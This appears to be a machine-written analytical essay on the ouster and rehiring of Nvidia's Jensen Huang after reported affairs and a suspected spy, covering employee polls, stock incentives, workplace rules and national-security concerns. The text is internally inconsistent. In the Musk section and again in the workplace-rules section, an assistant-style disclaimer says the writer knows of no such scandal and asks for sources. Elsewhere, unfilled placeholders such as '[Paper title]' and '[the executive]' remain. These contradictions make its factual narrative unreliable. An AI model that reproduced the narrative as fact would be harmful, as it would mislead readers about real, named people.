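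One employee wrote "I stand by Jensen" in a companywide email and demanded an explanation of his exit. Another resigned over the company's lack of openness, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang's exit*. Leaving a well-paid job is much stronger evidence of feeling than a signature, but this engineer was objecting to how the board had handled the matter, and people could object to that whether or not they wanted Huang back.

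High support for Huang is believable, because his staff liked him before the scandal. Nvidia wrote on its blog that 99% of employees approved of him in the 2026 ranking by Glassdoor, a site where people review their employers. Asia Business Daily's *Even if You're Chinese, It's Okay* reported that his rating in Blind's own 2023 survey was 96%, the highest of any chief executive in the United States, followed by Walmart's chief executive with 88%. These ratings don't measure whether employees would want him to keep his job after a scandal, but a leader who starts at 96% or more can lose many supporters and still have a large majority.

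### Employees who did not want him back

The day after the reinstatement, Landymore (2026) collected objections from Nvidia employees, reported by WIRED and Yahoo Finance, in *Nvidia Employees Disgusted by Decision to Rehire*. An anonymous engineer called it "the worst outcome", because Nvidia had already been harmed by losing Huang and its staff still had to work for "a jerk". Before the return, one employee wrote on an internal platform that the question was what people were ready to forgive, and doubted it would be comfortable to work somewhere that did not take such affairs extremely seriously. Another promised never to do any HR training again if Huang came back.

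Jason Sequeira, an engineering leader at Nvidia, was unusual in expressing his doubts under his own name. He wrote on LinkedIn that some people thought Huang's contributions had earned him another chance, while others thought exceptions for powerful leaders set a dangerous precedent. He added, "I don't have a clear answer."

A handful of comments can't show how common these views were, and "disgusted" in Landymore's headline describes only some of the people he quotes. But the comments do show that "everyone" would be wrong as a description of the whole company, and Blind's results also suggest this. If 12% of all employees had wanted Huang to go, that would have been 3,600 people even at the old headcount of 30,000.

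Employees who objected to Huang had good reasons to keep quiet. In the hours after he resigned, about two dozen employees posted on LinkedIn in support of him, and WIRED found none supporting his departure. But LinkedIn posts carry people's real names, and Huang might soon be their boss again. By November 16 it was widely known that his allies were lobbying for his return. Landymore also points to Nvidia's talk of "one team" and a "super family", which makes it awkward to question the company's leader, and to reports that Huang humiliated employees to motivate them. Two of the women in the reported relationships worked at Nvidia, so some people may have stayed silent to spare them more attention.

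Employees who stayed quiet may also have supported Huang. Nvidia had nearly 4,000 employees in China at the start of 2025, and one employee told Phoenix that the China chat groups were quiet while those overseas were full of discussion. Yet the staff in China whom Phoenix interviewed were anxious about losing Huang, and one was already preparing to look for another job. Employees of Chinese origin worried that a new chief executive, eager to prove loyalty to the United States, would limit their careers. They therefore had a reason to want Huang back whether or not they excused his affairs.

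### What employees stood to gain

Many of Nvidia's employees own a lot of its stock. They can buy shares at a 15% discount, and much of their pay comes as restricted stock units, shares they receive in stages if they stay at the company. Wan calculated that an engineer who received $300,000 of these units in 2016 and never sold would now have nearly $70 million.

According to the most quoted figures, nearly 80% of employees are worth more than $1 million and about half are worth more than $25 million. People Matters traced these figures to a social media post about a survey of roughly a tenth of the staff. The second figure is hard to believe. If half of the 30,000 employees had at least $25 million each, they would own at least $375 billion, more than twice Huang's fortune. Many employees had also joined too recently to benefit from most of the rise in the shares. Those who answered the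 survey were probably richer than the rest. But even an employee with 10,000 shares gained about $390,000 on the day Huang returned.

Wan argued that the 97% vote, if real, was less about forgiving an adulterer than about employees protecting their own assets. This probably explains part of the support, but not all of it, since one employee told Phoenix that the fall in the shares was by then the least of their worries. Others remembered that Nvidia had avoided layoffs and handed out stock in 2022, when other technology companies were cutting jobs. Those employees had reason to be grateful to Huang as well as a financial interest in him, and no poll measured the two motives separately.

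An employee can also think Huang behaved badly and still want him back for the sake of the share price. The polls covered only whether he should stay, so they are better evidence that employees thought he was good for Nvidia than that they found his conduct acceptable.

The same shares make it expensive to object, because employees who leave usually give up their unvested stock. One former employee calculated that leaving had cost more than 15 million yuan, roughly $2 million, in a single year. Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia's staff turnover was 2.7% in 2023, compared with 17.7% across the chip industry. Employees may stay because they are happy, but some may stay mainly for the stock, since former employees also told Fortune about yelling in meetings. Someone in that position could disapprove of Huang's return but keep quiet at work to avoid losing the stock.

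## Private matter, workplace breach or security risk: how the industry divided

I don't know of a Jensen Huang scandal or of any public reaction to one by Elon Musk, though it may have happened after my training data ends. I can't write this paragraph as reference material without sources, because it would make serious claims about real people that I can't verify. If you share the reporting and Musk's posts, I can write the paragraph from them.

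### Was it a private matter?

The case for leaving [the executive]'s infidelity to his family starts with who was hurt. He broke a promise to his wife, and she gains nothing when strangers discuss it. An affair also reveals little about whether someone can run a company. *[Paper title]* ([year]) accepts this much, although it is otherwise very critical of him. It argues that infidelity alone should not end a career, and that many boardrooms would be emptier if it did.

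Anne Wojcicki, co-founder of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, has been through this kind of exposure. She and Google's Sergey Brin announced their separation in 2013, and the media soon reported that he had had an affair with an employee. Wojcicki knows both Jensen and Lori Huang. According to Internetua, she told Bloomberg that it is terrible when the whole world suddenly intrudes on your private life.

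But Wojcicki did not think the causes were entirely private. She said that power corrupts, and that people do stupid things once they believe nothing can touch them. She also thought everyone shares the blame for helping these executives think of themselves as gods.

Investors are slow to challenge a founder who made them rich, and directors are afraid of losing him. They make many small concessions, and he can end up doing as he likes.

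What Huang told other people also complicates the privacy defence. Internetua reported that he and Nvidia had at first denied the relationship with the suspected spy, and he later told senators that he had not volunteered his affairs to the board. Someone can fairly refuse to answer questions about his marriage, but a false denial by a listed company is different because shareholders rely on its statements. Once US officials suspected the woman of spying, the directors needed to know about her to do their jobs.

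Huang's best-known defenders mostly relied on arguments other than privacy. Ackman vouched for his character, Sweeney and Fridman stressed his importance, and several people attacked the board. Estadão's *Musk e líderes do Vale do Silício se unem* (2026), a Portuguese version of a New York Times article, reported that Sweeney accused Nvidia of serious governance problems and thought someone had manipulated the directors into removing Huang. Pavel Durov, who runs the messaging app Telegram, called Huang's error a beginner's mistake and advised founders to have no board and to be the board themselves.

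Durov's advice would remove the board, one of the few groups that can tell a founder no. Wojcicki and Lane Fox thought that kind of check was missing. The advice also would not work for Nvidia, because a company listed on an American stock exchange has to have a board. Huang owns 3.6% of the company, and the directors are also there to look after the interests of the shareholders who own the rest.

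### Did it break the rules of work?

A relationship between a manager and someone he manages can cause trouble even when both of them want it. The manager influences the other person's pay, promotion and reputation, so turning him down or later breaking up with him could harm that person's career. Bo Young Lee, Uber's chief diversity officer for five years from 2018, took a stricter view in NPR's *For workplace culture champions, Jensen Huang's return is 'unfathomable'* (2026), arguing that people in subordinate roles cannot properly consent, "simply for the fact that there is this power differential". She thought people were playing down Huang's reported relationship with an executive because the woman was senior and well paid, and said neither should matter.

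A company can justify a rule on the grounds that neither it nor the manager can be sure a yes was free, because a subordinate who felt pressured has good reason to hide it. It doesn't need Bo Young Lee's stronger claim, which, taken literally, would mean that no couple who met as boss and employee ever got together freely. That is hard to believe, and one could also object that the claim treats a wealthy executive who could easily find another job as if she could not make up her own mind. But even a rich executive could find it expensive to leave Nvidia, because employees who leave usually lose their unvested stock.

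Lane Fox argued that a relationship with someone whose career you control changes the organisation around it, "however consensual" it is. Other women in the company can no longer trust that people win promotion on merit, and assistants have to keep the secret and rearrange diaries for months. The couple's consent does not answer these colleagues' complaint, because they never agreed to the arrangement.

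Some companies ban relationships between managers and their staff, while others require couples to disclose them so that one partner can move to a different manager. Such a move doesn't work for a chief executive, because everyone at the company ultimately reports to him. He can only tell the board and let the directors decide the employee's pay and promotions.

I don't know of a scandal like this involving Jensen Huang, so the paragraph covers only general company policy. Any claim about his conduct would need a reliable source.

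A second set of reports made it harder to believe that Nvidia's staff could easily say no to Huang. On November 20 the New York Times described how he treated his employees. *Jensen Huang Was Reportedly Fixated on Humiliation* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarised the findings. Huang reportedly told one employee that he would rip off their arms and use them to beat the employee to death. He preferred group meetings to individual ones and presented this as transparency, but some employees thought it let him berate managers in front of their own staff. Anyone who wanted to confront him also had to do it in front of others. According to *If Jensen Huang Were Jessica Huang* (Ariella Steinhorn, 2026), he once said he would "rather torture you into greatness".

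These accounts come partly from unnamed insiders, and employees who backed Huang described a supportive company. Both could be true, since a boss can be generous to many people and cruel to some. Shouting at staff is also different from having affairs with them. The reports matter here because an employee who has seen a boss humiliate colleagues has more reason to fear disappointing him.

#### What the code of conduct settled

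There is little dispute that Huang broke Nvidia's rules. The board found his behaviour "inconsistent" with the company's code of conduct, and he told employees on November 24 that he had violated it. The remaining disagreement is over the penalty.

Bo Young Lee called the reinstatement "unfathomable". She thought the directors had in effect told Nvidia's employees, and all of Silicon Valley, that they could break the rules as long as they admitted it. The board's statement that it was satisfied with Huang's candour partly supports her view.

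A defender of the board could reply that breaking a code of conduct does not always have to mean dismissal. Directors can consider how serious the breach was, whether the person admitted it and what the company would lose. Huang also lost his job for eleven days, apologised to the whole company and accepted a new process for his direct reports to complain about him to the board. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether Nvidia would take back an ordinary manager in under two weeks if he had relationships with people on his team. If not, Huang got an exception, and his supporters have to justify it.

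#### How other companies treated their chief executives

Intel, another chip company, is the closest comparison. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, resigned in June 2018 after the company learned that he had once had a consensual relationship with an employee, which Intel prohibited for managers. Lane Fox gave two other examples. McDonald's fired Steve Easterbrook in 2019 for a relationship with an employee, and Nestlé dismissed Laurent Freixe in 2025 over an undisclosed relationship with a direct subordinate.

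None of the three got his job back. Each left over what his company described at the time as one relationship, whereas Huang reportedly had relationships with two employees and with Alice Huang. Nvidia was lenient compared with the three men's companies.

These comparisons are less conclusive than they look, because a board that quietly ignores an affair usually leaves no public trace. Nobody knows how many chief executives did the same as Krzanich and kept their jobs. None of the three had founded his company, and founders do sometimes survive such stories, as Brin did at Google. But Travis Kalanick, one of Huang's loudest supporters in 2026, had co-founded Uber and still resigned as its chief executive in 2017, after investors turned against him over the company's culture.

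McDonald's first believed that Easterbrook had had a single consensual relationship with an employee and let him leave with a large severance package. It later found evidence of sexual relationships with three more employees and sued him. In 2021 he returned cash and shares worth about $105 million.

#### Whether Huang got gentler treatment

Aileen Lee of Cowboy Ventures noticed that people treated Huang more gently than other leaders accused of improper behaviour. She wondered whether this was because they had started to worship the rich and had made money from him themselves. Freada Kapor Klein, an investor who has long campaigned against harassment in technology, told NPR that Huang's quick return sent the message that "all that matters is money", and that a person seen as a singular talent can make his own rules.

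Some of the difference has an innocent explanation. NPR pointed out that nobody has accused Huang of predatory behaviour. Several venture capitalists resigned in 2017 and 2018 after female entrepreneurs accused them of sexual harassment, which is worse than a consensual affair with an employee and deserved harsher treatment. This doesn't explain why Krzanich, Easterbrook and Freixe fared worse than Huang, since their relationships were reportedly consensual too.

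Kapor Klein also thinks the industry has slipped back since 2017. That year, she and her husband, Mitch Kapor, used their position as early Uber investors to criticise the company in public, and she hoped that Kalanick's resignation would teach the industry something. She now thinks "tech bro culture" is at its strongest in decades, and she blames this partly on President Trump's attacks on diversity programmes. Companies have closed such programmes and cut the jobs of the people who ran them. If she is right, Huang might have kept his support even if he had made people less money. With only one case, it is impossible to separate the effect of the industry's culture from that of the money he made people.

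Several women also suspected that being a man had helped him. According to Internetua, a former Google executive who founded an AI startup told Bloomberg that angry messages filled her group chats with other women leaders after the resignation. The women were disappointed that men in charge were still using their influence to start relationships with subordinates. Huang's good reputation made it worse, and Aileen Lee described people asking, in effect, "Even Jensen?"

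Emma Hinchliffe, who edits Fortune's coverage of powerful women, argued in *Jensen Huang's Chinese spy scandal would never happen to a female CEO* (2026) that a woman who reaches the top has to be more disciplined than a man, because a single bad decision can become her whole legacy. She also found it hard to imagine a female chief executive making time for a string of affairs.

Hinchliffe's claim about a smaller margin for error is plausible, but her inability to imagine a female CEO in a similar scandal is weak evidence for it. Women run 11% of Fortune 500 companies, or about 55 of them. Even if they had affairs with employees as often as male CEOs do, there would be roughly eight scandals involving men for every one involving a woman. Hinchliffe also treated the spying allegation as an established fact, which it isn't.

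The former Google executive worried about Colette Kress too. She saw Kress's promotion to interim chief executive as a glass cliff, in which a woman is put in charge during a crisis, when she is most likely to fail. Kress had a hard start. Hinchliffe relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had "belittled" her in an August meeting and compared her to a deer in the headlights. But boards often turn to the chief financial officer in an emergency, as Intel did with a man, Bob Swan, when Krzanich left, so Kress was a normal choice whether or not the job was fair.

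Ro Khanna (2026), the Silicon Valley congressman, saw the issue as class rather than sex. He wrote on Substack two days after the reinstatement that people are angry because the rich and powerful play by different rules, and that Huang had become "a symbol of elite impunity".

### Was it a security risk?

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, told CBS News that it was outrageous not to see the affair as a national security risk. Nvidia's board had said on November 8 that it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets.

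Both positions could be right, because Moolenaar was talking about the risk of damage, which can exist even if no damage follows. The board's statement was weak evidence that there had been no damage, because nobody had yet looked for any.

Jensen Huang says he never gave Alice Huang sensitive information. *Spy vs. AI* (2026), by the business professor and podcaster Scott Galloway, places the case in a long history of commercial theft. One of its examples is a British mill worker who memorised the design of a cotton-spinning machine and took it to America. Nobody could memorise the design of a modern chip, which has billions of tiny parts. But a chief executive could still let slip when a new chip is coming, which customers will get it first or what officials have told him about export rules, all of which a foreign government would like to know.

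An executive's secret affair can create a blackmail risk because someone who knows about it can threaten to expose it. Disclosure removes most of that risk. US rules for granting security clearances follow similar reasoning, treating sexual behaviour as a concern if it leaves someone open to coercion, and as less of a concern once nobody can use it against them. But disclosing one affair doesn't remove the risk from any that remain secret.

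Influence, which the former CIA analyst Peter Mattis named as another aim of honeytraps, is harder to rule out. In *The Jensen Huang Lesson*, Jill Filipovic (2026) asked whether Huang really believed in selling chips to China or whether Alice Huang had influenced him. If she had, her views could have reached the president through Jensen Huang's lobbying.

Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars in China, however, so its chief executive had an obvious reason to lobby for sales there whoever he was seeing. Comparing his arguments about China before and after he met Alice Huang would be one way to test Filipovic's suspicion. If his position stayed the same, Alice Huang probably didn't cause it. Filipovic also wrote that Nvidia had sold $4.8 billion of chips to a company Alice Huang led and that the chips then went to China. Filipovic presented this and the spying as settled, but both remain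 allegations.

Huang's supporters asked for proof. The Stand With Jensen letter called for "due process, not mob justice", according to Grenada Chronicle's *Why Silicon Valley is backing Nvidia ex-CEO Jensen Huang after his ouster* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. Asking for evidence before calling someone a spy is fair, but intelligence agencies rarely publish their evidence because doing so can expose how they got it. The public might therefore not see any even if the allegation were true.

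A company also has to manage risks it cannot prove. If officials suspect that a foreign intelligence service is targeting the chief executive, the directors can limit his contacts, check his devices and question him without first deciding that the officials are right or that Huang did anything disloyal.

By November 23 the board had heard from senior government officials, which gave it better grounds than it had for its first statement. Those officials could have seen the intelligence, so their view is worth more than the directors' own. But they were not neutral, because Trump had reportedly known about the suspicions and chosen not to act, partly to protect Nvidia's sales. If his administration had called Huang a danger, it would have been admitting that it had left the danger in place.

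### What chief executives said in Menlo Park

On November 16 and 17, while Huang was out of a job, the news organisation Semafor held a forum for technology leaders and officials in Menlo Park, California. The Associated Press collected their comments in ABC News' *What tech CEOs are saying about the saga around Jensen Huang’s exit* (2026). Most of the business leaders praised Huang, and all of them avoided judging him.

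Sam Altman of OpenAI, who lost and regained his own job in 2023, said he felt "personal strong empathy" for Huang and called him a hero of his. He said he did not know enough to judge whether Huang should return. He came closest to commenting on the conduct when he said "Heroes have flaws." He said he was extremely grateful because OpenAI and Nvidia had made early bets on each other.

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave much the same answer. He said he did not know enough of the details to take a side on Huang's return, but thought Huang deserved admiration and respect "no matter what". But if the board didn't bring Huang back, he said, it should promote someone from within, because Nvidia was too complicated for an outsider. The audience laughed when he rejected any comparison with his own departure as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, which he said had been planned for years.

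Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did not expect the scandal to affect the company. Amazon buys Nvidia's chips and also makes its own, and Jassy said it would remain Nvidia's partner "either way". Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, told the Associated Press that everyone who had made a name in AI in the past four or five years had Huang to thank. He gave no opinion on whether the board should reinstate Huang.

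Altman, Bezos and Srinivas admired Huang much as Musk did, but none of them joined his call for Huang's return. Altman and Bezos may have meant what they said, since the investigation was a week old and neither had any way of knowing what had happened inside Nvidia. Even without inside knowledge, they could have said in general terms whether a chief executive should have relationships with people he manages, but it was safer for customers of Nvidia not to answer.

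Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary from 2021 to 2025, said the scandal had drawn attention to the rules on exporting sensitive technology. In office, she had told chip companies the rules and expected them to comply, putting national security first while costing the companies as little revenue as she could. She said they weren't always happy, because they wanted to sell as much as possible. If US suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, telling Nvidia the rules would not have been enough, because Megaspeed, the customer, broke them after the sale.

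### Who spoke and who kept quiet

The former Google executive expected criticism of Huang to stay muted because, she said, many technology leaders need Nvidia's chips and do not dare to criticise him openly. According to Estadão, Nvidia controls about 90% of the market for the advanced chips used in large AI projects, and Huang has turned it into a kind of central bank for startups that need chips and money. A startup founder who called his conduct unacceptable would have risked their own company's future, especially once it seemed that Huang might return.

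NPR met this reluctance when it contacted two dozen women who work in technology. Kapor Klein was one of the few willing to talk. NPR found that Huang's reported behaviour at work had been discussed privately, but women did not seem eager to discuss it in public. The women who declined did not necessarily agree with Kapor Klein. Some may have had no strong view, and many employers forbid their staff to talk to reporters.

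Praising Huang carried no such risk, since Kress was unlikely to punish anyone for having liked her predecessor. The public comments therefore probably make the industry look more forgiving than it was. Mills found investors who defended Huang in public and complained in private, which fits this explanation.

X adds its own bias. A few people with very large followings get most of the attention there, and short, blunt posts spread better than careful ones. About a dozen famous founders and investors, including Musk, supplied most of the quotable support for Huang. Nearly all of them are rich men, and they might well worry about what a board could do to them. An engineer or a human resources manager might see the same events differently.

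Journalists choose sources who will talk, and for an article about division they need sources who disagree. Bo Young Lee and Kapor Klein have spent years working on how technology companies treat their staff, so they know the subject well but are more likely than most to be shocked. Hinchliffe, Lane Fox, Galloway and Filipovic were writing opinion pieces, which reward strong views. Even inside Nvidia, the reported reaction varied with who was asking. Thousands of people who said they were employees signed the petition, while Kabas (2026), in *Affairs shattered Huang’s ‘cult of personality’ within Nvidia, current employees say*, found some disillusioned employees.

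Quotations like these are good evidence of which arguments people in technology were making, and of what some powerful people were willing to say under their own names. They can't show how many people held each view, which an anonymous survey of workers at many companies could measure with separate questions about the affairs, the rules and the security risk.
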